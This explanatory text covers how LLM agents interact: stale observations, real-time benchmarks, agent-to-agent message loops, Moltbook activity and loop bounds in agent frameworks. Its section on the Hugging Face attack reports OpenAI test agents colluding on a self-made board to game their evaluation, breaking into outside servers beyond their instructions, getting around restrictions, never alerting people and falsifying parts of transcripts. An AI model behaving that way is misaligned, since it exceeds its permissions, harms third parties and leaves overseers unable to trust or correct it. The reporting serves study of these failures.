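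The model planned each resident's day in outline, then divided the plan into smaller and smaller blocks of time. When a resident observed something new, the model chose whether to continue the plan or react. Conversations began as reactions. Suppose a resident on a walk comes within range of a neighbour. The harness retrieves what he remembers about her, and the model has him ask about her son's music project. They take turns speaking, and each reply is based on the speaker's own memories and the conversation so far, until the model ends the conversation for one of them. The exchange enters both memory streams and can affect what either resident plans or says the next day.

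In the best-known run, the researchers gave one resident the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Residents spread the invitation in conversation, and some of the guests arrived at the right place and time. The common clock helped them coordinate, since "five o'clock" meant the same tick for everyone. Because the clock ran inside the program, the simulation could wait for a slow model call, so slow planning never made a resident miss the party. Live agent communities on the internet have no shared clock that waits for slow model calls.

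### Two agents and one calendar

Suppose the woman from the earlier examples shares a calendar with her husband, and each of them has an agent that can change it.

- At 10:30:00, her agent reads the calendar and finds Thursday at two o'clock free.
- At 10:30:05, his agent reads the same calendar.
- At 10:30:20, his agent enters a dentist's appointment for Thursday at two.
- At 10:30:45, her agent enters the plumber for the same time.

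Her agent acted on a stale observation, because the calendar had changed in the 45 seconds between the agent's reading it and adding an entry. The two entries are also conflicting writes, meaning changes to the same thing that can't both stand. If the calendar tool adds entries one by one, the family has a double booking. It's worse if the tool saves the whole file each time, because her agent then saves its old copy with the plumber added, and the dentist's appointment disappears without an error message.

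Longer steps make stale observations more likely. If other people and agents change the calendar at random moments, λ times an hour on average, and a step takes d hours from reading to writing, then the chance that something has changed in between is

1 − e^(−λd)

With six changes an hour, a 45-second step has about a 7% chance of working from an old calendar, compared with 63% for a ten-minute step. Not every change matters, since a new entry for Friday doesn't affect Thursday. But agents that respond to each other tend to make changes in bursts, and the formula underestimates the risk during a burst.

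When agents share an environment, one agent's action can make another's observation out of date before the other acts. A shared tick, on which all the agents step together, makes this happen at regular times but doesn't prevent it. Terry and colleagues describe two agents, Alice and Bob, who try to step onto the same square. If the program always handles Alice first, Bob's observation is already out of date when the program gets to his move. Taking turns would prevent the problem, but one agent would have to wait whenever the other was working.

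Database programmers solved much of this long ago. The calendar tool can return a version number, say 41, with the calendar and accept a change only if the number is still 41. In the example, his agent's entry would raise it to 42. The tool would then refuse the plumber's entry and return the new calendar, and her agent would need another step to find a free time. A program can also use a lock, which lets one agent reserve the calendar before reading it while the others wait. If that agent crashes, the others may wait a long time.

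These methods protect only the calendar. Her agent might have emailed the plumber to confirm Thursday before trying to save the entry. The tool can still reject the entry, but it can't unsend the email. A sensible harness would make the agent reserve the time before writing to the plumber.

### Environments that change while the model is thinking

An observation can also become stale without a second agent, because cars move, offers expire and people reply to messages. Most tests of language-model agents hide this problem by stopping the environment until the model has chosen an action:

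s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t)), however long a(t) takes

Here T is the rule that gives the next state. In a real-time environment, the state changes after a fixed interval Δ whether or not the model has finished:

s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t)) if a(t) is ready within Δ

s(t+1) = T(s(t), default) otherwise

The default might be to stand still or keep moving in the same direction. If Δ is long enough, the two loops are the same.

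Meta's research platform *ARE* (2025) runs simulated environments on their own clock, separately from the agent and the user. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) used it to test agents on a simulated phone with twelve apps and 101 tools. The test has 800 scenarios written by people and 320 variants that add random faults and distractions or replace the apps with other agents. New emails and replies arrive while the model is generating text. The harness queues notifications and adds them to the context before the next model call, so if a call takes two minutes, a message may reach the agent two minutes late.

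In one scenario, the agent must ask several colleagues who is ordering a cab, and order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. A separate program checks every action that changes something, including whether the agent took it within the allowed time. The agent loses no points for looking things up, but doing so takes time.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best overall score, at 42.1%. The table gives the percentage of scenarios it completed at three reasoning settings, to show how longer reasoning affected its performance on ordinary multi-step tasks and on tasks with deadlines.

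| GPT-5's reasoning setting | Multi-step tasks | Tasks with deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

Froger and colleagues then repeated the deadline tasks with the model's thinking time set to zero on the simulated clock. The success rate of GPT-5 at its high setting rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and that of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. In about a third of the scenarios, GPT-5 could find the right actions but had taken them too late. It still failed the other two-thirds without any delay, so slowness explained only part of its failures. The harness may also have lowered the scores, since it allowed only one tool call per step and some scenarios needed several actions in a short period.

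These models are from 2025, and *ARE* predicted rapid improvement on the test, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The experiment with the clock is still informative because it separates choosing the wrong action from choosing the right one too late.

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of agent in three games: crossing a busy road, steering a snake towards food that soon disappears, and cooking alongside a partner who doesn't wait. They measured time in tokens, so that faster hardware wouldn't help, and advanced the game one step every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. A "reactive" agent had to answer within each step, while a "planning" agent could reason for as long as it needed and then carry out a series of moves.

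The two agents failed under different conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reactive agent's score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones. The planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the time per game step shrank. In one game, it steered the snake into a wall by following a plan made for a position the snake had already left.

### Thinking and watching at the same time

The remedies researchers have tested either give the model new information before it finishes reasoning or make it act before then. AgileThinker, a system by Wen and colleagues, runs two models in parallel. One reasons at length without interruption. Near the end of each game step, the other reads the latest game state and the first model's unfinished reasoning, then chooses a move. AgileThinker scored 0.50 on the hard games and 0.58 under the greatest time pressure, far above the worst-performing agent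 in each condition.

AgileThinker kept its advantage when time was measured with an ordinary clock. In the cooking game, it scored 0.89, compared with 0.57 for the reactive agent and 0.00 for the planning agent. But each game step lasted six minutes, which is slow for a cooking task. The system also needs a setting for how much of each step the faster model gets, and the best value differed between games.

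Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a single small model, with 4 billion parameters, to make this trade-off itself. It played two games, *Frogger* and *Snake*, which advanced every 50 to 400 tokens. The games started at a slow pace and gradually sped up over training. During training and testing, each new game state entered the model's context as soon as it occurred, even while the model was reasoning.

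The analysis separates logic errors, in which the agent makes a losing move, from real-time errors, in which it loses because it hasn't moved in time. The test was a *Frogger* task that the models hadn't trained on, where the frog has to cross the road and come back. At the fastest pace, a model trained in a game that pauses until the model moves lost every time because it acted too late. A model forced to answer within each interval was never late but made a losing move in 76% of games. The model with the new training won 69% of games, lost 19% to real-time errors and lost 12% to logic errors.

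Adding observations during reasoning helped most when the model had time to use them. In *Snake*, it raised the average score on familiar tasks from 0.56 to 0.94 with 200 tokens per game step, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 with 50. These results come from one small model in simple games, and the training requires control over the speed of the environment, which isn't possible in settings such as real traffic.

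Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, tried to get similar behaviour without any training. Their software runs several streams of the same model at once. Each stream writes to its own block of the model's internal memory, which stores the text so far in processed form, and can read the other streams' blocks as they grow. For example, one stream can reason about a problem while another explains its progress to the user. The separate blocks prevent streams from overwriting one another. If several streams have to write to a shared report, the programmer can add a lock.

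The first experiments tested whether an agent could use information that arrived while it was reasoning. The agent began with an incomplete maths problem and received the missing detail later, or began with a misleading image that the software then replaced. It could often adjust, but accuracy fell faster for late images than for late text, partly because the agent had sometimes already given its answer.

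A more practical test used 34 tasks in which the agent watched a computer system's logs for faults such as memory leaks. An ordinary agent that read everything before answering solved 21. The asynchronous agent solved 19, but it answered after reading only 55% of the log entries on average. An ordinary agent that could also answer early solved 16. With so few tasks, a difference of two or three is weak evidence. The asynchronous agent needed less than half as many rounds of computation as the agent that read everything, but it ran about two streams in each round, so it reduced waiting time more than total computation.

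The result also depended on an instruction in the prompt to consider only resource problems and keep reasoning short. Without it, the model spent so long on unrelated details that it fell behind the logs, and its accuracy dropped below 10%. In two scenarios from the video game *Doom*, the asynchronous agent reacted much faster than an ordinary agent using the same model and kept the benefit of reasoning. When the researchers let the model design its own streams, it did well in one scenario and worse in the other.

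Running streams in parallel also creates a safety problem. A harness can have one stream act and another check its actions, but Yakushev and colleagues warn that a fast stream may take a harmful action before a slower one can stop it. The checking stream would then also be working from an outdated observation.

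## What happens when agents' messages set off one another's steps

Suppose the woman's landlord also has an agent, and late one evening it emails hers to propose a plumber's visit on Thursday at two. The email triggers a run of her agent, which accepts. The acceptance triggers a run of the landlord's agent, which sends thanks and asks where the plumber can park. Her agent answers and asks whether the plumber could look at the boiler too. Neither person mentioned parking or the boiler, and both are asleep. The exchange continues because each run ends with an email that triggers a run of the other agent.

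In the notation for the agent loop, one agent's action takes the place of the other's incoming message:

cA(t+1) = U(cA(t), aA(t), oA(t), aB(t))

cB(t+1) = U(cB(t), aB(t), oB(t), aA(t))

As before, c is an agent's context, a its action and o the environment's response. For simplicity, both agents step together.

No term in these equations stands for a person. The person's request was in the first context, and it makes up less of the text as messages accumulate. If the request has 50 words and each message has 100, the request is a third of the text after one message and about 2% after twenty. Its influence can be greater than its share of the text, because developers train models to give instructions extra weight. But each reply mostly answers the message before it, so the topic can shift a little every time, and a harness that compresses long conversations may lose the request's original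 wording.

Whether an exchange dies out depends on how many new messages each message sets off. Call the average R. If R is below 1, one starting message leads on average to a total of

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

messages, including itself. That is 2 messages if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. Two agents that always answer each other have an R of exactly 1, and their exchange goes on until something else ends it. In a shared channel with n agents, where each answers any message from another with probability q, R is (n − 1)q. Two agents that answer half of all messages soon fall silent. Four agents with the same habit have an R of 1.5, so their traffic tends to grow. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for infections.

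### Two agents in conversation

CAMEL (2023), a system from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, was an early example. One language model played a user and another played an assistant. A person supplied an idea for a task and two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. The models then exchanged instructions and solutions with no further human messages. Sometimes the assistant began giving instructions, and sometimes the pair got stuck thanking each other and saying goodbye.

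*Agents of Chaos* describes several deliberate attempts to cause such loops among OpenClaw agents. In an early attempt, a person was keeping the apparent loop going. In the third, an agent read its own messages and treated them as coming from a twin. In the fourth, two agents relayed messages to each other. The paper reports that they kept talking for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens, and set themselves a new project that nobody had requested.

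The nine-day conversation shows that two agents can keep talking and change the subject without a human message at each turn, but researchers set up the relay, so it isn't evidence that agents start such exchanges on their own. The pair averaged under 7,000 tokens a day, and 60,000 tokens would have cost less than four dollars at GPT-4's 2023 prices. A faster exchange, or one that included the full history in every context, could cost far more.

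### Models with no task

If conversations between agents drift away from the request, one way to find out where they go is to give a model no task and feed its output back to it. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google three times each, for a total of 18 runs of ten cycles. As soon as the model completed a cycle, the harness called it again with the full history, and the model's last response served as a private note for the next cycle. The agent could store notes in a database and send messages to a human operator, but could do nothing else outside the program.

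The prompt told the model, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Szeider sorted the results into three patterns:

- In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. One run of OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies, devised an algorithm in which simulated ants also leave warning scents, and wrote a program to test it. The agent couldn't run code, so it spent the last cycle checking the program by reasoning and listed four bugs.
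- In four runs, the agent carried out experiments on itself. One run of Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that its next cycle would begin with a message to the operator, but it began by reading its stored notes instead.
- In seven runs, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Grok 4 showed a different pattern in each run. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and model design rather than to self-awareness.

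The set-up may have encouraged some of this. The prompt described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that exists in cycles, which encourages it to explore and to write about cycles. Operators gave only short answers, but in the Gemini run they supplied examples of emergence that the agent then applied to itself. Where the software allowed it, Szeider also set the models to choose their most probable tokens nearly every time, so three similar runs of one model are weaker evidence of a stable tendency than they look.

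These agents always found something to do, while the OpenClaw agents in *Agents of Chaos* rarely started work unasked. Their prompts probably account for much of the difference. Szeider's prompt required the model to choose what to explore, and the harness called it again no matter what it wrote. An OpenClaw agent, by contrast, can end a heartbeat without doing anything.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 report on the model's testing, describes conversations between two copies of the model that were given little instruction. The copies nearly always turned to consciousness and their own existence. Many conversations moved on to mutual gratitude and spiritual language, and some ended in emoji or almost empty messages. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. The same drift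 appeared in some tests that began with a specific task.

Feedback can turn a mild habit into an extreme result. Suppose a model's reply is on average 5% warmer than the message it answers. A person would probably steer the conversation elsewhere, but a second copy of the model has the same habit, so after 30 messages the warmth has grown by a factor of 1.05³⁰, or about 4.3. This is only one possible explanation for the drift. If it is correct, pairs of different models should settle on different subjects, or on none.

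### How much of Moltbook ran by itself

Moltbook, an online forum modelled on Reddit and open only to AI agents, started in late January 2026. Within days, agents had posted about their consciousness, announced a religion based on crustaceans and declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". *Agents of Chaos* reports 2.6 million registered agents in the first weeks.

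People could also write the posts that many took as evidence of what agents do among themselves. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, recounts that security researchers at Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million claimed agents. Reporters at 404 Media found that a security hole let anyone post as any agent.

Li tried to separate the two kinds of activity by their timing. Moltbook's instructions told OpenClaw agents to visit at intervals of at least four hours, so an agent that posts only on its heartbeat should post fairly regularly. A person who tells an agent to post can do so at any moment. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average:

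CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

This coefficient of variation is near 0 when the gaps are nearly equal. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, whereas gaps of 1, 1, 12 and 2 hours, which have the same average, give 1.16. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as under human influence.

The study covered 55,932 agents over two weeks, but its method required at least five posts per agent, and only 9,838 agents had that many. Of these, 15.3% posted regularly, 54.8% posted irregularly and 29.9% fell in between. Taken at face value, these figures mean that people were prompting most of the active agents.

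The timing is a weaker guide than this suggests. Suppose an agent checks the forum every four hours with nobody involved, and posts at each check with probability p. Its coefficient is then

CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that checks every four hours counts as autonomous only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its checks. If it posts at half of them, its score is 0.71 and it falls in the mixed group. If it posts twice in quick succession at every check, the gaps between its posts alternate between almost nothing and almost four hours, and its score is close to 1. The method therefore probably misses many agents that ran on timers.

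It can also err the other way. The regular agents made a median of 11.3 posts a day, or about one every two hours, which is too often for a timer that goes off at most once every four hours. Some may have been simple scripts. Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of all the comments collected up to 5 February, nearly all on that one day and often within seconds of each other. A person with a script can produce a lot of automatic activity that no agent started on its own.

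Li checked the method using the shutdown that followed the security breach, when Moltbook went offline for about two days and cancelled every agent's login. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, and Li takes this as confirmation that human-run agents came back first. But the paper also reports that agents with regular timing rose from 9.2% of active agents before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and explains the rise by saying that the regular agents came back first. Operators had to reconnect every agent by hand, so the order of return may mostly reflect how closely they were watching.

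Li also traced six widespread topics, including the religion and the claims of consciousness, to the first agent that posted about each. None of these agents was clearly autonomous, but only four could be classified by their timing. Autonomous agents were also rare to begin with, so four classifiable agents picked at random would have had about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) of including no autonomous one. The topics became less common after the restart, which Li reads as a sign that people had kept them going. However, the phrase "my human" declined by more than most of the topics did, and Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

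When a timer started an agent and the agent wrote about "my human," no person was prompting it at that moment, but the topic came from a file people had written.

The evidence on how agents responded to each other is clearer. Each post drew about 17 comments on average, but only 6.2% of the comments Li collected answered another comment. The rest answered a post directly. Each comment therefore set off about 0.06 further comments on average, which is an R far below 1 in the arithmetic above, so conversations nearly always ended at once. When one agent commented on another's post, the second commented on a post by the first in about 1% of cases, compared with 20 to 30% in human social networks. Li had full threads for only 11.6% of all comments, mostly from busier posts, where longer conversations should be more common.

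Agents can also influence each other without replying, when they read and imitate popular posts. Researchers disagree about whether this happened on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that neither feedback nor direct interaction did much to change what its agents wrote, and that no agent kept a leading position for long. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), which introduced a large collection of the posts, cites work in which agents drifted from their assigned roles and moved towards the kind of content that others upvoted. Moltbook is poorly suited to settling the question because so many of its posts came from people and scripts.

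### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had organised the attack on a message board they had set up themselves. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the main source on how the agents influenced each other. The investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack.

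OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Each was supposed to work alone on a practice target and use only one specified weakness. The test's designers had unintentionally made this impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave each other text in an internal service they all used. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to the internal model.

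The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. People at OpenAI unintentionally contributed to the later growth by launching more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July.

Unlike the emails between the woman's agent and the landlord's, these messages didn't have to start an agent's steps, because tool results were already triggering them. A message entered an agent's context when the agent read the board, and changed what its next steps were for. Messages also outlasted the agents that wrote them. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer went on to assign work to hundreds of other agents.

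Over three days, the agents' messages went from a request for help with one task to discussion of an attack on Hugging Face. Within hours of the request, agents were looking for a cheat that would work on every task, and then for information about how the test scored their answers. Some thought that private datasets on Hugging Face might contain clues, and on 11 July they broke in. By that afternoon, about 60% of the traffic on the board concerned the attack. No person had asked for any of this, and the original instructions ruled out anything other than exploiting the specified weakness.

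A shared mistake drove much of the work. Agents had concluded from a paper about the test that the scoring would check how they reached their answers, and they put great effort into getting around that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't using one. Agents did correct other errors on the board. When one wrongly predicted when a wave of restarts would hit their virtual machines, others soon refuted the prediction because they could see that the restarts hadn't come. But an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it couldn't observe the scoring, and the mistaken belief survived.

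### How messages drew agents in or held them back

Some agents joined because another agent had assigned them work. The newcomer with the large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that traced back to the newcomer.

But most agents joined without a direct order. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 of the 100 mentioned information about the scoring, 25 mentioned an assignment or division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the classification closely.

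Agents also used the participation of others to justify their own. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly took part.

Messages from other agents even led some agents to give up their own chance of success. The coordinating agent told others to find agents with almost no budget left and recruit them for experiments that would probably ruin their tasks. One agent agreed, then tried to delay its part by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result could "save hundreds", and the first agent apparently went ahead. An agent with a very large remaining budget also hesitated, until others told it to sacrifice its run.

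Other messages led agents to hold back. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. After an agent's run ended during a risky experiment, others posted warnings not to repeat it, and agents became more careful. But the conventions were unreliable. One agent announced a plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then proceeded. Another agent read about the attack and decided to stay out because the attack was malicious. This is the only complete refusal that Wijk and colleagues describe.

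No agent warned a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so. In some, the agent reasoned that reporting wasn't its task or that it had no way to reach anyone. Some agents posted their concerns on the board instead, where the other readers were mostly agents doing the same thing.

It is hard to tell how much the messages themselves contributed. Agents were already trying to cheat before they found the board, so the impossible tasks explain part of the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have done alone, but nobody has run the same test without a board. An OpenAI researcher said the company had also trained agents to work with other agents in certain cases, so they may have taken messages for legitimate instructions. This could help explain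 why the board differed so much from Moltbook. By a strict count, about 25,000 of the board's roughly 63,000 messages, excluding files, were replies addressed to or from a particular agent. Agents on the board shared a model, a kind of task and a reason to want each other's results, while few pairs of agents on Moltbook had all three in common.

### When people noticed

There were other boards before the July one, and OpenAI dates the first entry to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. Eastland reports in *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face* that OpenAI had unknowingly given the agent an impossible problem, and that in one case staff had forgotten to upload a file that the task needed.

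People saw parts of what was happening several times before they understood it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the June alert. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* and Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) give the order of events after the disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | What people saw or did |
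|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents using a board; they let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates an outage that the agents' heavy traffic had caused, and pauses some evaluations over the following days |
| 6 July | OpenAI replaces the shared service, which erases the messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI approves a restart of the experiments |
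| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack; OpenAI asks whether it was affected by it |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

People also failed to pass on information. OpenAI acknowledges that the people who led the response on 5 July didn't know about the message board their colleagues had seen in May. They dealt with a security fault and erased the messages, but the next set of agents had the same kind of impossible tasks and built a new board within two days of the restart.

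No one knowingly ended the attack at its height, either. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process shut them down, but they don't know which one. Most of the activity was over by the time Hugging Face acted.

### What the investigators could see

The investigators' access improved over three visits. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts and part of the board. A later set of about 285 transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity on the board, and the final set of about 1,300 covered just over 90%. To test this coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent look for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 of them. The figures for the size of the board and the number of participants are therefore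 fairly reliable for those few days.

The agents' motives are less certain. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, and copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they caught only later, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also couldn't run the internal research model. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, the investigators found.

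OpenAI set the period from 26 June to 13 July, and both sides agreed on seven questions, which did not cover the training runs in May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that this affected some of their decisions about the text.

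collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* provides some evidence of a wider pattern. It describes about 18,000 posts on a little-used German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were apparently working on timed web searches and were supposed to read the internet without writing to it. They pooled answers and shared ways around their restrictions. The investigators believe this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. They call their account a best guess because they could read the posts but not the agents' reasoning. Activity on the wiki fell sharply a day after OpenAI employees found out about it.

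## What makes a loop stop

The two agents arranging the plumber's visit can email each other all night, even though every one of their runs ends normally. A run can end in two ways: the model outputs a reply with no tool request, or the harness reaches a bound. With limits of N steps, B tokens and T minutes, the harness ends the run after step t if

done(a(t)) or t ≥ N or tokens used ≥ B or minutes elapsed ≥ T

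Here, done(a(t)) means the model's output at step t contains no tool request. That condition depends on the model's assessment of whether the task is finished, while the harness can check the other three conditions by counting.

Ending one run doesn't prevent the next. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher confronted the agent Ash for publishing his name and pressed it for one concession after another. Ash announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but replied whenever somebody new addressed it. The announcement was only text, so the harness kept calling the model for each incoming message. Ash had no mute function, so it couldn't carry out its decision to stop.

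A limit on each run wouldn't end the emails about the plumber either. If each run takes three steps, none will reach a cap of 50. The harness would need a limit that covers the whole exchange, such as a maximum number of automatic replies per email thread or a daily token budget.

### Bounds in common frameworks

A framework is a ready-made harness that programmers adapt to their own agents. Most frameworks offer some kind of limit on a loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones. The setting is max_iterations in LangChain, max_iter in CrewAI, and max_turns in OpenAI's Agents SDK, which raises an error when a run exceeds the limit.

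LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, represents an agent as a graph. Each node is a piece of work, such as a model call, and the connections determine which node runs next. Its recursion limit caps the number of super-steps, which are rounds in which all the nodes that are due run in parallel. LangChain gives a default of 25 for the JavaScript version. If the model and the tools are two nodes that alternate, that allows 13 model calls with 12 rounds of tool use between them. But if one node divides a job among 100 workers that each call a model, those 100 calls count as a single super-step. The limit therefore guarantees that the run ends but only loosely limits its cost.

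LangGraph raises an error when a run exceeds its step limit. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* says the error is meant to prevent infinite loops, but LangChain also warns that a complex graph can reach the default limit naturally, and shows developers how to set a higher one. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, on LangChain's forum, nirgi asked how to stop an agent just before the limit, because the error seemed to discard everything the agent had produced. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes how the developer's code can read a counter of the remaining steps and return the unfinished result before they run out.

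A limit on steps doesn't limit time, since a tool call that never returns can hold a run at step 7 indefinitely. A timeout on each step prevents this. With at most 50 steps and two minutes for each, a run ends within 100 minutes.

A harness can also prompt a person for input when it reaches a stopping point. Older versions of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for conversations between agents, have a setting for this called human_input_mode. With ALWAYS, the harness prompts the person every time the agent receives a message, and with NEVER it doesn't prompt them. With TERMINATE, it prompts them only when the conversation is about to end, because a message meets the stopping condition or the agent has reached its limit on automatic replies. The person can then let the conversation end or write a message that continues it.

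### What a long run costs

Long runs cost more than their number of steps suggests, because the model reads the whole context again at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. The first step reads 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000, and step n reads 1,000 × n. The total for n steps is

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n(n + 1) / 2

If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history and the model reads the whole history at every step, a 50-step run processes 1.275 million tokens, although the final history is only 50,000 tokens long. Doubling the run to 100 steps roughly quadruples the total to 5.05 million. By the same calculation, a budget of one million tokens limits the run to 44 steps.

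Caching reduces the price of rereading. The company that runs the model stores the processed form of text that the model has already read, and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. If a reread token costs a fraction r of the normal price, the cost of n steps, measured in full-price tokens, is

1,000 × (n + r × n(n − 1) / 2)

When r is one tenth, 50 steps cost as much as 172,500 full-price tokens. The second term still grows with the square of n, so caching only delays the problem. Caching also works only while the beginning of the context stays the same, and cached text expires if it goes unused for a while. Using an agent that runs every 30 minutes may therefore cost the full price each time.

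Compaction, the compression of a long conversation, shortens what the model rereads. Suppose that after every ten steps the harness has the model replace the history with a summary of 1,000 tokens. No step then reads more than 11,000 tokens, and the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. These are the costs in full-price tokens, including what the model reads in order to write the summaries:

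| | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history reread at full price | 1,275,000 | 5,050,000 | 20,100,000 |
| Caching at a tenth of the price | 172,500 | 595,000 | 2,190,000 |
| Compaction every ten steps | 358,000 | 738,000 | 1,498,000 |

Caching is cheaper for shorter runs, and compaction becomes cheaper somewhere between 100 and 200 steps. A harness can use both, but each summary changes the beginning of the context, so most of the cached text can no longer be reused. Compaction can also make a run longer, because the model may repeat a failed attempt that the summary leaves out, much as AutoGPT repeated sub-tasks that had dropped out of its input.

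### Loops that nothing is sure to end

Hou and colleagues looked for agents whose code doesn't guarantee that a run will end. They define an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering model calls, tool calls, other agents or workflow steps without an effective stopping condition. A feedback path is a route through the program by which the result of one pass leads to the next. Most runs of such a program may end quickly because the model usually stops calling tools. The fault is that nothing else would end the run if the model kept calling them.

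Their main example comes from bisheng, an open-source project. One function sends requests to models from the Chinese company Moonshot. Simplified, it works like this:

```
repeat while finish_reason is empty or "tool_calls":
    call the model with all the messages so far
    read finish_reason from the model's reply
    for each tool the model has requested:
        if it is the web search:
            add the reply and a tool message to the messages
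        otherwise:
            leave this inner loop
```

The model's reply includes a finish_reason, which is "tool_calls" whenever the model has requested a tool. The loop therefore continues as long as the model keeps requesting searches, and each pass makes the list of messages longer. If the model requests some other tool first, the program leaves only the inner loop and calls the model again with the same messages. Only the model's output can make the function exit, since it has no maximum number of calls and no timeout.

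A search for the word "while" would not find most loops of this kind. In many frameworks, the programmer registers a tool in one place and the framework runs it from another, so the code never shows the loop as a loop. Hou and colleagues wrote an analyser, IAL-Scan, that reads a program's code without running it and proceeds in four stages:

1. It translates the code into a common set of facts, such as model calls, tool calls, additions to the message history, exits and limits. This includes connections that the framework creates behind the scenes.
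2. It joins these facts into a graph and looks for groups of nodes in which every node can be reached from every other, since only such a group can repeat.
3. It keeps the groups that an agent can actually enter and that contain something costly or something that grows, such as the message history. It then identifies what controls the repetition, for example a counter, an error or the model's output.
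4. It checks whether a bound covers the path that repeats.

An agent can run forever even if its code contains a limit, because the limit may not cover every loop. Suppose an agent may take ten turns to write a report, and a second model then grades the report and sends it back if it isn't good enough. The ten-turn limit applies to each attempt, but nothing limits the number of attempts, so the grader can keep sending the report back. A limit of five attempts would cap the total at 50 turns.

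Hou and colleagues ran the analyser on 6,549 agent projects written in Python. It found 340 possible infinite loops in 264 projects. The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to help filter out harmless ones, which left 74 reports. Two researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 68 infinite agentic loops in 47 projects. The other six had a bound that the analyser had missed, such as a counter kept outside the loop.

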